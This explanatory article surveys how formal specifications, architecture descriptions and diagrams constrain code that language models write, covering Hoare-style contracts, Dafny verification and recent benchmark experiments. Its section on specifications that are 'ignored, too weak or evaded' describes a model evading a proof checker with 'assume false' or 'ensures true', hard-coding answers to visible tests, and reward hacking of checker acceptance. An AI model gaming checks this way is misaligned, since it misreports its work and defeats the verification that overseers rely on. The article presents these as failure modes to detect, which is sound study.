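# How far formal specifications constrain the code that AI models write

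## What a specification is and how it can act on a code generator

A software specification states, separately from the program itself, what the program must do or how its parts must fit together. Developers write specifications to agree on a goal before the work starts and to judge the result afterward. A specification is formal when it is written in a language with an exact meaning, such as a logic, so that a machine can decide or prove whether a given piece of code meets it.

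Interest in specifications has revived since large language models, which produce text piece by piece from learned probabilities, began to write software. A coding agent (a language model that writes, runs and revises code over many steps using tools) can build an entire feature from a short request, and the person who asked for it may never read the code. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the "intent gap". Lahiri argues that language models widen this gap because they write code faster than people can review it and because their mistakes look plausible. Developers therefore try to give the generator something more precise than a request, such as a diagram of the system or a logical formula for each function. How much such a document constrains the code depends on what kind of document it is and how the developer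 uses it.

### From prose to logical contracts

Suppose a function must take a list of whole numbers and return the same numbers in increasing order. The loosest specification is the sentence "sort the list", which leaves open whether the order should rise or fall and what happens to numbers that occur twice. Such ambiguity is easy to miss. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], where one reader expects [1, 2, 3, 4] and another [1, 3, 4]. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit organise AI coding around longer written requirements. Such requirements help people trace code back to the reason for it, but they are still prose, and no machine can check code against them.

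At a larger scale, an architecture description lists a system's components, the connections it permits between them and the design rules they must follow. For example, it might allow the reporting component to call the sorting component but forbid the sorting component to access the database. Architects usually draw these descriptions in UML, the standard family of software diagrams, or write them in an architecture description language, a notation precise enough for automatic analysis. *From Requirements to Java code* (Bucchiarone, Di Ruscio and colleagues, 2009) lists 26 of these languages, the oldest from 1990. Twelve of the 26 were no longer supported when it was published. UML became dominant in industry, but according to the same chapter it has no well-defined semantics, so a diagram can be highly structured without being formal, and two people can read it differently.

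A typed interface gives a function's name and the kinds of data it takes and returns. For example, `sort` takes a list of integers and returns a list of integers. A compiler checks that the code matches the interface, but the interface constrains the code very loosely, since a function that returns its input unchanged has the same type as one that sorts it.

Beyond types, Lahiri arranges the checkable forms of specification along a scale. A test fixes one input and its expected output, such as [3, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 3]. A code contract is a condition that the program evaluates at run time, such as that no number in the result exceeds the next one. Logical contracts state such conditions for all inputs, with phrases like "for every position i". They are written in languages such as Dafny and Verus, whose tools can prove them. Domain-specific languages, which are notations for one narrow field,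 are at the far end of the scale. Their specifications are so complete that a compiler derives the program from them. Lahiri's example is 3DGen, in which AI agents translate the prose of network standards into such a notation and a compiler then generates the code that reads the network messages. 3DGen has covered 20 standard formats.

The forms differ in how many runs of the program they cover. Tests cover the inputs somebody thought of. A run-time check covers every input that arrives, but detects an error only when it happens. A proof covers all possible inputs, but takes the most effort to obtain.

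### Fixed translation rules and learned generators

Engineers generated code from specifications long before language models existed. In model-driven engineering, a developer draws a model of the system, and a program called a template turns each element of the model into code by filling in a predefined structure. One template mentioned in *A Hybrid Approach for EMF Code Generation* (2025) takes a class from a UML diagram and outputs the matching Java class. The same model always yields the same code. From this, Cabot (2026) concludes in *Vibe-driven model-based engineering* that code generated from a correct model is also correct and doesn't need testing. That holds only if the templates are correct too, but every project on the same platform reuses them, so their makers can justify testing them exhaustively.

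Bucchiarone and colleagues show how tightly fixed rules can constrain code. Their process first analyses the architecture with a model checker, a program that searches a design's possible behaviours for one that violates a requirement. It then translates the architecture into Java in which components can communicate only through the connectors the architecture declares, and can call each other's methods only in ways consistent with the called component's declared behaviour. The specification binds here because the translator cannot write anything else. But the output is a skeleton, so for the sorting task, rules of this kind would supply the class and the method's name and types, and a person would still have to write the sorting. Cabot likewise notes that a rule-based generator cannot go beyond the platforms and features its makers foresaw.

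A language model has the opposite profile. It can write the sorting, and almost anything else, because it holds no translation rules. It works with tokens, which are short pieces of text, and assigns each possible next token a probability given everything before it. For a prompt c, the probability of a program made of the tokens w₁ … wₙ is the product

Pr(w₁ … wₙ | c) = Pr(w₁ | c) × Pr(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × Pr(wₙ | c, w₁ … wₙ₋₁).

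A specification in the prompt is part of c. It changes these numbers, often a great deal, but the formula does not distinguish requirements from remarks. Two runs on the same prompt can also produce different programs. Several groups now combine the two kinds of generator. The system in *A Hybrid Approach for EMF Code Generation* uses templates for the Java classes, with each method's specification embedded as a comment, and adds a language model because templates alone cannot finish the process. Cabot would let each project choose its generator, but would keep an explicit model of the system at the centre either way.

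### What it means for code to satisfy a specification

In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation that ties a program to two statements: if the first is true before the program starts, the second will be true when it finishes. The first is now known as the precondition, P, and the second as the postcondition, Q. For a function p that maps an input x to an output p(x), the specification (P, Q) admits this set of programs:

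A(P, Q) = { p : for all x, P(x) implies Q(x, p(x)) }.

A program satisfies the specification, or conforms to it, exactly when it belongs to this admitted set, whether or not anyone has checked.

For sorting, suppose P is true of every list and Q requires only that the output be in order, meaning that no number in it exceeds its right-hand neighbour. A function that always returns the empty list satisfies this specification, since the empty list has no neighbours to compare. So does a function that always returns [7]. The specification is weak in that it admits programs its author would reject.

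The repair is to also require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, with every number occurring exactly as often as it does in the input. This rules out the empty-list function, since for the input [3, 1, 2] the number 3 occurs once in the input and never in the output. If the specification required only that the same numbers occur in both lists, [3, 1, 3] could come back as [1, 3]. The rearrangement condition alone would allow a function that returns its input unchanged, but together with the ordering condition it leaves one acceptable output for each input. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026), a machine-checked study of one sorting method, defines a sorting algorithm by this same pair of conditions.

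Strengthening a postcondition or weakening a precondition can only remove programs from the admitted set. If a postcondition Q′ implies Q, then A(P, Q′) lies inside A(P, Q), because any output that satisfies Q′ also satisfies Q. If P implies P′, then A(P′, Q) lies inside A(P, Q), because a program that handles every input allowed by P′ also handles every input allowed by P. For example, if a developer promises that no number will occur twice in the input, a sorting function that drops repeated numbers is admissible, because it correctly sorts every list the promise allows. Without the promise, that function is no longer admissible. Hoare originally stated these rules as rules of inference about proofs. Meyer and Weber (2025), in *Meanings as programs*, derive them from plain set theory and say that one specification refines another when it has a stronger postcondition and a weaker precondition.

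The extreme cases are easy to write by accident. A specification can be vacuous, meaning that every program or nearly every program satisfies it, or contradictory, meaning that no program does. The shortest vacuous specification in Dafny is `ensures true`. A developer would create a contradictory one by adding to the sorting conditions that the first number must stay first. The input [2, 1] would then have no acceptable output, because its only ordered rearrangement begins with 1. That one input makes the specification contradictory, even though [1, 2] and many other lists still have an acceptable output. Meyer and Weber call a specification feasible if every input that the precondition allows has at least one permitted output. Their example of an infeasible specification is a real square root with a precondition that allows negative numbers.

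A contradictory precondition admits every program, whereas a contradictory postcondition rules them all out. For example, if P requires the list to have fewer than zero elements, P(x) is false for every x, so the implication holds whatever the program does. A checker is therefore correct to accept any program under this specification.

Hoare stated that his 1969 notation describes a program's results only if the program terminates. Under this reading, an endless loop satisfies every specification, even a contradictory one, because it never produces a wrong output. The definition above assumes that p(x) exists, so it also requires the program to terminate on every input that satisfies P. Textbooks call this stricter reading total correctness and Hoare's reading partial correctness.

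Even the full sorting specification leaves much of the program open. It constrains only the input and the output, so it admits fast methods, slow methods, and a program that tries every rearrangement until it finds one in order, which for 20 different numbers can take more than two quintillion attempts. It also doesn't limit memory or determine whether the code is in one function or spread across forty files. To control structure, an author needs conditions on the program's text, such as a rule that the sorting component may not use the database. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition broad enough for both kinds of condition, in which a specification denotes a set of programs. A precondition and a postcondition together denote one set, an architecture rule denotes another, and an author who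 imposes both allows only the programs that belong to both sets.

How far can one push the control of outputs? Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, built a language in which the programmer writes only constraints and a language model supplies the code and the proofs. Each function must come with a proof that an acceptable output exists,

for all x, P(x) implies that some y satisfies Q(x, y),

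and a proof that there is only one,

for all x, y₁ and y₂, if P(x), Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂) hold, then y₁ = y₂.

Sorting whole numbers passes both the existence and uniqueness tests. "The output is in order" fails the uniqueness test, and the version in which the first number must stay first fails the existence test, so Djinnlang would reject either before producing a program. Sorting people by age would also fail the uniqueness test because two forty-year-olds could come out in either order, so whoever writes the specification would have to say which comes first. Requiring both tests leaves the model no freedom over results, but it doesn't constrain performance. Henniger and colleagues list the remaining dangers, including code that is deliberately slow on certain inputs and code whose running time leaks a cryptographic secret.

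### Prompt, restriction and check

The same specification can act on a code generator in different ways, and the strength of the guarantee depends more on how the specification acts than on its wording.

The simplest way to use a specification is to put it in the prompt. The chance that the output conforms is then the sum of Pr(p | c), the probability of generating program p given the prompt c, over all programs p that the specification admits. A clear specification can push this sum close to 1, but nothing forces it to equal 1, and the developer cannot tell from the prompt whether a particular output conforms. Prose and diagrams without exact meaning can only be used this way, unless someone first translates them into a formal specification.

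A specification can also restrict the generator while it writes. In constrained decoding, a program running alongside the model blocks, at each step, every token that would break a formal rule. This guarantees only that the code follows that rule, which must be one that a machine can check on unfinished code, such as bracket matching or a type rule. A requirement such as "the output is a rearrangement of the input" concerns what the finished program does when it runs, and no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether it meets such requirements.

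A specification can instead act afterwards, as a check on finished code. A sound check accepts only conforming programs, however unreliable or even hostile the generator is, but it may accept none. If each attempt independently has a chance a of passing, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ. For a = 0.2 and five attempts, this is about 67%; for a = 0, it is zero however many attempts are made. In practice the attempts are not independent, because tools return the checker's error messages to the model. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) used this approach in a large test of code written to formal specifications, usually with five attempts per task.

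A proof checker is meant to be sound in this sense, unlike tests, which a program can pass and then fail on the next input. The checker accepts code only with a valid proof that the code meets its formal specification. It breaks this claim into proof obligations, single logical statements that must each hold. For example, the website of Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, shows a function that takes a natural number N and must return its integer square root, an r such that r² ≤ N < (r+1)². The code starts with r = 0 and adds 1 while (r+1)² ≤ N.

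This code is correct, and Dafny rejects it. The checker does not know how many times the loop will run, so it needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true from one round to the next. The missing line is r² ≤ N. Once the programmer adds it, the obligations are short:

- The invariant holds at the start, because 0 ≤ N for every natural number.
- A round preserves it. The loop goes on only if (r+1)² ≤ N, which is the invariant for the new value of r.
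- When the loop stops, r² ≤ N still holds and (r+1)² ≤ N has become false. Together these are the postcondition.

Dafny sends such statements to an automatic solver and accepts the program if the solver proves them all. For a sorting function that inserts one number at a time, the invariant would be that the numbers handled so far are in order and the whole list is still a rearrangement of the original.

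When a verifier rejects a program, the code may be wrong, the specification may be wrong, or both may be right and the proof may lack a hint. Councilman and colleagues tested their own verifier for Ansible, a language for configuring servers, on 21 code-generation tasks. It could prove correct code correct in 83% of cases, so a developer who accepted only verified code would have lost some correct programs.

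A verifier's acceptance of a program is only as reliable as the components it depends on. Hoare already noted that a proved program can be fully relied on only if its compiler and the hardware are also correct. These belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the proof's guarantee to hold, including the proof checker and the specification. The approach is attractive because the trusted base excludes the language model. But Henniger and colleagues concede that if the verifier has a bug, the user is left depending on an unsupervised model.

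### Ignored, too weak or evaded

When a specification fails to deliver the program its author wanted, the cause can lie in three quite different places.

The generator may produce code that violates the specification, even when the specification is correct. For example, the prompt asks for a rearrangement in increasing order, but the code drops repeated numbers, or it sorts correctly but calls the database, which the architecture rule forbids. This is the characteristic failure of prompting, and a sound check prevents such code from getting through.

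Code can satisfy its specification and still not be what the author wanted, because the specification may be too weak or wrong. Councilman and colleagues compare the set of programs that satisfy the specification with the set U of programs the user would accept. If the specification is accurate but incomplete, U lies inside the first set, and the problem is the programs outside U that still satisfy the specification. The empty-list function is one of these when the specification requires only that the output be "in order". A wrong specification is worse than an incomplete one, because if the author wrote "decreasing" for "increasing", the check rejects every program the author would have wanted.

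No checker can close this gap. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) explains that code can be compared with a specification mechanically, but no algorithm can compare a specification with the user's intent, because that intent is informal. *Theory of Programs* (2015) goes further and holds that one can ask whether a specification is consistent but not whether it is correct, because there is nothing to judge its correctness against. That is true within the mathematics, but a user who receives an empty list still has reason to complain, and the practical problem is noticing the specification's weakness in time.

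Lahiri proposes a way to partially test a specification without any code. The test takes an input with its known correct output, changes the output to a wrong one, and checks whether the specification rejects it. For example, sorting [3, 1, 2] should give [1, 2, 3]. If the output is changed to [1, 2], a specification that only requires the output to be in order accepts it, while the full sorting specification rejects it. In the 2024 paper, this test exposed a flaw in a specification for finding the elements that two lists share, which human reviewers had labelled strong. The specification required every returned element to occur in both lists and no element to appear twice, but it did not require all the shared elements to be returned, so the empty list satisfies it. The method requires known correct outputs, and therefore somebody who knows what the user meant.

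Bursuc and colleagues report a benchmark task nearly identical to the sorting example. Its specification should have described a function that sorts a list and removes duplicates. It required the result to be in order, and it required that a number be in the result if and only if it is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result. The second requirement reads naturally, but it allows the result to omit any number. A number missing from the result does not occur exactly once in it, so both sides of the "if and only if" are false and the condition holds. A language model returned the empty list for every input, and the proof checker accepted the proof. A comment under the theorem gave an example with the expected output [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123], which the empty list does not match, but proof checkers ignore comments. The team also inspected a random sample of the successful solutions by hand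 and found that roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications damaged by poor translation from another language.

Finally, the code can evade the check. Most proof languages have a command that tells the checker to assume a statement without proof, which is useful while a proof is unfinished. In Dafny, a model could write `assume false` and then return the input list unsorted. Anything follows from a falsehood, so the checker would accept every obligation. The model could also replace the postcondition with `ensures true` and prove that instead. Bursuc and colleagues screened for both moves and barred the model from altering the specification. A better specification would not help in either case, because the checker never proves the statement the author wrote. In the empty-list case, by contrast, the checker proved exactly what the author wrote, and the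 theorem is true.

With tests, it is harder to distinguish satisfying a weak specification from evading a check. A developer might ask for a sorting function and supply three visible tests, which the agent can see while it works. The agent then writes a function that recognises those three lists and returns the stored answers. This function satisfies a weak specification if the tests are the whole specification, but if the specification is the sentence "sort the list" and the tests only enforce it, the function passes the tests without meeting the specification. Held-out tests, which the developer keeps back to judge the result, would expose the problem in either case. Agents do behave like this in some experiments.

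Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a stated goal or check while defeating its purpose. It covers the stored answers and the `assume false`, and also the empty list, because the term describes the result and not a motive. The models in the vericoding benchmark normally received no prose description of the task, so a trivial answer may have been the most reasonable response to a weak specification. Reward hacking is specification gaming of a score or a training reward, though many papers use the two terms interchangeably. The distinction matters once developers use a check to train a model as well as to filter its output. If the model is rewarded whenever the proof checker accepts its code, and the specification requires only that the output be in order, the empty-list function gets the same reward as a real sorting function, and its proof is far easier to find.

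## Experiments with architecture descriptions and diagrams in the prompt

Researchers measure how much a specification in the prompt changes a model's code by describing the same task in different ways and scoring the resulting programs. *BaxBench* (2025), a benchmark in which models write the server side of web applications, made an early comparison. It gave three models the same requirements once as plain text and once in OpenAPI, a standard format that lists each request a web service accepts and the exact structure of its reply. With OpenAPI, the share of programs that passed the functional tests at the first attempt rose by 9.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7.9 for o3-mini and 5.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share that was also secure rose less, by 1.9 to 3.9 points. All three models are now old, and an OpenAPI file describes only what a service does for its callers, not how its parts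 fit together.

### One system in five formats

*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026) extended the comparison to architecture. The test system is a small task manager with seven components: a router that receives web requests, five services (for users, projects, tasks, comments and notifications) and an event bus, which is a shared channel where services announce events so that others can react. The system must follow six rules: services must not call each other directly, each service must keep its own data, only the router may handle web requests, a task may only move forward from "to do" to "done", the program may not use outside libraries, and each service must have its own file. The architecture description also lists 25 routes (requests such as "assign this task to that user") and gives reasons for the main decisions.

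Canedo wrote this description in five formats. The first is ordinary prose. The second combines diagrams in Mermaid, a text notation for diagrams, with a numbered list of the rules. The third adds a full OpenAPI file to the second. The fourth uses C4, a scheme that divides a system into nested levels. The fifth consists of typed interfaces in TypeScript and rules about which files may import which. The formats differ in content as well as notation, although Canedo calls them equivalent in information. The OpenAPI version contains nearly everything in the Mermaid version and adds exact data formats and status codes, so a difference between those two may come from the extra content rather than the notation.

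Six models built the system from an empty folder, three times from each format, which makes 90 trials. They could write files and run commands for up to 50 turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded every program from 1 to 10 on architecture, completeness, code quality and compliance with the rules, without knowing which format the program came from. The mean overall grades were:

| Format | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
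|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 8.42 | 7.33 | 5.58 | 6.08 | 5.83 | 5.75 |
| Mermaid and rules | 8.50 | 7.17 | 6.42 | 6.92 | 6.42 | 6.00 |
| OpenAPI, Mermaid and rules | 8.42 | 6.58 | 7.25 | 6.83 | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| C4 | 8.33 | 6.83 | 6.42 | 6.75 | 6.67 | 6.83 |
| TypeScript interfaces | 8.42 | 7.50 | 7.08 | 6.83 | 4.50 | 6.67 |
| Best minus worst | 0.17 | 0.92 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 2.42 | 1.08 |

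Canedo concludes that format hardly matters for the two strongest models, Sonnet and GPT-5, and matters a good deal for the other four. The Claude models fit this conclusion well, with a spread of 0.17 for Sonnet and 1.67 for the weaker model. The OpenAI models don't fit it, because GPT-5 has a slightly larger spread than GPT-5-mini. Gemini Pro has the largest spread, but most of it comes from one cell, the 4.50 for typed interfaces. Without that cell, the spread would be 1.09. The 4.50 is also inconsistent with the idea that more structure helps weaker models.

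Three trials per cell are also very few. Sonnet's three programs from the Mermaid description scored 7.25, 8.75 and 9.50, and Haiku's scored between 5.50 and 8.00. Scores for the same model and prompt therefore varied by more than two points, which exceeds almost every difference between formats. Canedo reports no significance tests and describes the interaction between format and model as exploratory.

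Gemini Flash, the weakest model, had the most striking result. An automatic count found 33% of the routes in its code when it worked from prose and 100% when it worked from typed interfaces. Canedo attributes this to interfaces already being code, which the model can fill in without translating anything. However, Flash also reached only 33% from OpenAPI, which spells out every route, so the lack of a checklist can't fully explain the low score from prose. Flash's averages are all 33%, 67% or 100%, as they would be if each of the three programs per format contained either all the routes or none that the counter could find. In that case, one of the three programs from prose was complete, compared with all three from typed interfaces. If format made no difference, four complete programs out of six would include all three from typed interfaces one time in five. Canedo argues that the result needs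 no statistical test because the count is exact, but it is exact only for those programs, and another run of the same model may give a different count.

A small side experiment gave a much firmer result. Sonnet built the system three more times from a prompt that listed the features, routes and data but didn't describe the architecture. The overall grade was 5.08, compared with 8.42 when the prompt described the architecture in prose. All 25 routes were present, but none of the three programs had an event bus. Sonnet instead wrote request handlers around one shared data store. Part of the gap in grades arose because the judge graded the programs on rules that Sonnet had never seen. Even so, a prose description was enough to make Sonnet build a structure that it never chose in three attempts without one.

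In the same experiment, a score of 100% on the automatic measure of compliance is weak evidence that the code follows the architecture. Canedo computes the score from the components present, the communication between them, the rules, the routes, data ownership and file layout, and stresses that typed interfaces were the only format to reach 100% with all six models. But the programs that Sonnet wrote without being given an architecture scored 96.8%, with no recorded violations. They lost only 3.2 points even though communication counts for a fifth of the score and they had no event bus to communicate through.

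The judge is not a reliable substitute. Its grades for rule compliance had a correlation of only 0.21 with the automatic score, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For Gemini Pro with typed interfaces, the judge's mean grade was the lowest in the experiment, but the automatic score was 100%. In 11 of the 90 trials, the automatic check found no violation but the judge gave 5 or less for compliance, often because services depended on each other in ways that don't show up in import statements. The judge also made at least one clear mistake in the other direction, giving a perfect 10 to a program with a forbidden import. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same programs, the correlation between its compliance grades and Sonnet's was 0.37.

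One required feature shows why graders disagree. When somebody comments on a task, the system must notify the person assigned to it. The Comment Service stores which task the comment belongs to, but only the Task Service stores who is assigned to that task. The Comment Service may not call the Task Service or read its data, so code that makes a direct call to find the assignee would provide the feature but break this rule.

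One way around this is for the router, which may talk to both services, to look up the assignee first and pass the name to the Comment Service with the comment. The Comment Service then includes the name in its announcement on the event bus, where the Notification Service can read it. Sonnet's best programs from the Mermaid description did this, with code comments that referred to the recorded reasons for the rules. Alternatively, the Notification Service could listen for assignments and keep its own list of who has which task. Sonnet's programs from prose either used improvised workarounds, such as intercepting events or republishing them through the router, or silently broke the rule. The automatic check recorded no violation in any of them.

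The router solution may not be correct, because Canedo elsewhere lists coordination between services through the router among the violations that the judge caught. The six rules don't define how much the router may do on behalf of a service, so two careful graders could disagree about the same program. Changing the format of the specification would not fix this gap.

### UML models and pictures

In *Is there a future for models in the LLM era?*, Calamo, Mecella and Snoeck (2026) tested UML, which Canedo did not. They took eight business cases, each with a written description, a class diagram and state charts, which show the stages an object can be in and the permitted moves between them. A rule-based generator turns such a UML model into a Java application and derives tests from the same model. The generator's own applications always pass all of these tests, which makes them an unusually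 strict point of comparison. Calamo and colleagues asked whether agents could write a modern web application that would still pass the tests.

Agents that ran mainly on the model Kimi K2.5 received the written description and the UML model in XML, a structured text format. Their applications passed 1,050 of 1,090 tests (96.33%), and three of the eight applications passed every test. When the same agents worked from the description and the old generated Java code, without the UML model, their applications passed only 66% of tests. Applications written from the old code by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger and more expensive model, passed 99.5%.

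Across all runs, the agents were weakest on the parts of the model that forbid something. They did worst on association multiplicity, which limits how many objects may be linked, for example by requiring every account to have exactly one holder. They passed 79% of those tests. Pass rates for state transitions were also among the lowest, with 80% for pairs of successive transitions. The agents passed 99% of the tests on inheritance between classes, which an agent can more or less copy from the diagram.

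Calamo and colleagues did not test the written description alone, so their experiment cannot show how much the UML model contributed to the 96.33%. An agent also adapted the tests to each new application, so the percentages don't all refer to the same tests. The same eight cases had 825 tests in one run and 1,238 in another.

If the diagram is an image, the model has to read it before it can follow it. Toi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Program Flowcharts on Code Generation Using Multimodal LLMs*, gave GPT-4o programming contest problems with and without a flowchart. The flowchart raised the average share of correct solutions from 74.93% to 85.11%. This is weaker support for diagrams than the increase suggests, because the flowcharts gave GPT-4o the answer in another notation. The team produced them automatically from a correct solution, and the prompt introduced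 the picture as an example of the solution code.

Toi and colleagues also drew coarser flowcharts, in which a single box replaces everything inside a loop or branch. The model averaged 71.93% with the coarsest version, slightly below the result with no picture, 75.09% with one level of detail, and 83.13% with two. The flowcharts helped only when they included details of the solution, and a diagram that an architect draws before the code exists is closer to the coarse version. The averages are also sensitive to single problems, because the easiest group contains only ten problems but counts for a quarter of the result. One more solved problem in that group accounts for 2.5 of the 10 points gained.

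Models also make mistakes when reading diagrams. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026) lists a preliminary study in which GPT-4V recovered 88% of the elements of class diagrams. At that rate, it would miss three elements in a diagram of 25. *Multilingual Multimodal Software Developer for Code Generation* (2025), which introduced a benchmark with UML and flowchart images, also reports that reading the images precisely remains a major difficulty. According to *A Formalism-Aware Reward Loop for Handwritten UML-to-PlantUML Generation* (2026), commercial vision models often get the rough structure of handwritten UML right, but omit or invent elements as the diagrams become more complex. In an architecture diagram, an invented arrow can make a forbidden dependency look permitted. Supplying the diagram in a text notation, when one is available, avoids this source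 of error.

### Structural rules and working code

Unlike Canedo, who varied how the prompt expressed a fixed architecture, *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026) kept the format fixed and varied the number of rules. Every prompt contained the same OpenAPI description of a blogging service with 19 operations, plus up to three kinds of structural rule. One required "Clean Architecture", a four-layer layout, from request handling down to data, in which each layer may depend only on the one below it. Another named the database, PostgreSQL or SQLite, and the third named an object-relational mapper, a library that translates between a program's objects and database rows.

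The prompts had four levels. The lowest named only the web framework, the library on which the service runs, and the next three added one, two and three kinds of rule. There were 80 tasks across eight frameworks. A test program sent 32 requests to each finished service and checked 291 assertions about the replies. Verifier programs searched the code for violations of the structural rules, and any run with a violation scored zero.

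Eight combinations of model and agent software passed more than half of the assertions at the lowest level. Their average pass rate fell from about 78% at that level to 49% at the highest, a loss of 30 points. Individual losses ranged from 14 to 46 points, and the decline was not always steady. GPT-5.2 fell from 78% to 27% with two kinds of rule, then rose to 48% with three. The runs for GPT-5.2 and two other models covered only 16 of the 80 tasks.

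Dente and colleagues classified 222 failed runs of two models, Qwen3-Coder-Next and MiniMax-M2.5, and found almost no violations of structural rules, although the name "constraint decay" suggests that agents drop rules as more are added. Only two of Qwen's failures (1%) were violations of a structural rule, and MiniMax had none. About 71% of the failures were logic errors, where the service started and had the right routes but gave wrong replies. In another 12% of Qwen's failures and 21% of MiniMax's, the service did not start.

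Each failed run has only one label in this analysis, so a program with a logic error could also have broken a structural rule. The team also recalculated the scores without the penalty for structural breaches. If agents had been abandoning the architecture to get the service working, these scores would have been much higher. They rose by at most 2.7 points for any combination at any level, and the average loss was still 28 points, which suggests that the agents mostly followed the structural rules but wrote code that didn't work correctly. Among the eight capable combinations, removing the penalty had the largest relative effect on Qwen3-Coder-Next in the OpenHands agent, which scored 30.0% at the highest level without the penalty and 27.6% with it. About 8% of the assertions it passed therefore came from programs that broke a structural rule.

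That conclusion depends on the verifiers, which are fairly lenient. The architecture verifier accepts a program if at least three of the four layers have their own folder and no file imports from a higher layer. The prompt also required that only the business layer access stored data, but a request handler that reads the data directly still passes because its import points downward. The check for the object-relational mapper requires only one import or an entry in the list of dependencies, so a program can pass it and still send its own database commands. The agents certainly kept the visible outline of the architecture, but it is less clear how faithfully they kept the rest.

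To find out why the functions broke, the team compared pairs of tasks that differed in a single rule. Naming PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19 points on average, SQLite by 14, and Clean Architecture by 9, while the mapper had no effect distinguishable from zero. A database rule restricts the program, but it also adds work, since an agent without one can keep everything in memory. Nearly half of Qwen's logic errors were wrong queries or crashes in the database code. The framework made a larger difference than any of these rules. Agents averaged 51% with Express and 24% with FastAPI for the same service. A good part of "constraint decay" therefore comes from the difficulty of using databases and certain frameworks correctly.

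This also resolves an apparent conflict with Canedo, whose architecture description improved the results. Canedo's judge gave higher scores to code that followed the architecture. The task manager kept its data in memory, and Sonnet implemented all the routes with or without the description. Dente and colleagues instead counted correct replies from services that usually needed a database. Including an architecture in the prompt can improve a program's structure and still make the program more likely to malfunction.

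### Designs as text and designs as checks

If agents lose track of a design while they work, it might help to run the design as a program. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CODESPEC* on adding features to existing software. Their agent divides the request into smaller requirements. For each one, it plans a chain of functions and classes that the feature will run through, and it justifies each link with the requirement and the existing code. It then turns the chain into two sets of checks. Architecture checks test whether each unit exists, connects to the next one as planned and passes on the right data. Behaviour checks run the code and examine outputs, boundary cases and state changes. After each round of edits, the agent receives the failures and tries again, until everything passes or its budget runs out.

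Wang and colleagues compared this with a version that gave agents the same design as text. For requests of 3,000 to 5,000 words, agents with the checks passed 71.8% of the hidden tests, and agents with the text passed 43.8%. In sessions of more than 200 turns, the figures were 65.2% and about 51%. These were the largest differences. With requests under 3,000 words or sessions under 120 turns, the two versions performed about equally well. The comparison used 30 tasks, so each of these groups is small.

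One of the tasks was to add distributed tracing, a record of how a request travels through a system, to the machine-learning tool MLflow. The agent with the textual design identified the main units correctly, but it omitted an import between two modules, used the wrong property to choose between cases and left one conversion unfinished. Most of the parts existed but didn't work together, and the program passed 56.7% of the tests. An architecture check can identify each of these errors.

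There are good reasons why such a report might constrain the agent more than the original text does. *ContextCov* (2026), which describes a tool for turning written project rules into checks, distinguishes two ways in which agents break a rule. Either the rule has no effect at the moment it matters, or the agent follows patterns in the surrounding code or takes the quickest way to finish. A failed check helps with both. The message arrives at the end of the context, just after the mistake, and mentions only what is wrong, so the agent doesn't have to find the relevant sentence among thousands of words. The agent also cannot treat the task as finished while the check fails and the budget lasts. Surrounding code can mislead the agent because it may already break the rule. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) found that 33 of 184 dependency rules in instruction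 files were already broken when developers wrote them.

The results only partly support this explanation. Without any checks, the agent passed 62.6% of the tests on the 30 tasks. It passed 64.0% with architecture checks alone, 66.6% with behaviour checks alone, and 70.7% with both, each with a standard deviation of five or six points. Behaviour checks are effectively tests, and an agent predictably does better when it can test its work. The gain from architecture checks alone was 1.4 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. The full method also cost twice as much per task as the agent without checks, \$0.18 against \$0.09.

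The loop also does not guarantee that the code matches what the user wanted. The model writes the checks itself, so a mistake in its design becomes a mistake in the checks. If the budget runs out, the agent delivers its code with checks still failing.

### Rules in long sessions

The advantage of checks over text grew with the length of the request and session, which suggests that models follow written rules less reliably as the context grows. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, measured this directly. Twelve models investigated a simulated server fault. In the second turn they read a policy with eight formatting rules, and between turns 5 and 25 they had to write a long report. Three of the rules were requirements, such as including an incident number, and the other five were prohibitions, such as using no bullet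 points.

In the condition without extra tool descriptions, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but it included the required incident number every time. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the same ban fell from 60% to 10%. Gamage offers two explanations, which the experiment could not separate. The policy may get less weight as the conversation grows. Requirements may also hold up better because each reply that follows one contains the required text as an example for the next reply, while following a prohibition adds no such example.

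The paper's title overstates its results. Gamage has per-rule records for only four of the models, and one of these, Gemma 4, followed nearly every rule at every length. Mistral's compliance with two of the five prohibitions hardly changed. At turn 25 it still avoided the word "however" in every report and the first person in 97%. The large declines were in compliance with the bans on bullet points and code blocks, which models often use in technical reports. Qwen failed one of the requirements more than half the time at every length. It is safer to conclude that models tend to follow a rule less over time when it conflicts with a strong habit.

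Coding sessions show a similar but weaker trend. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), the odds that an agent followed a deliberately trivial rule fell by about 5.6% with each additional function it wrote. At that rate, an agent that follows a rule 90% of the time at the start would follow it about 83% of the time ten functions later. The effect appeared in two of three coding tasks, did not grow evenly, and was first noticed while inspecting the data, so it needs a separate test.

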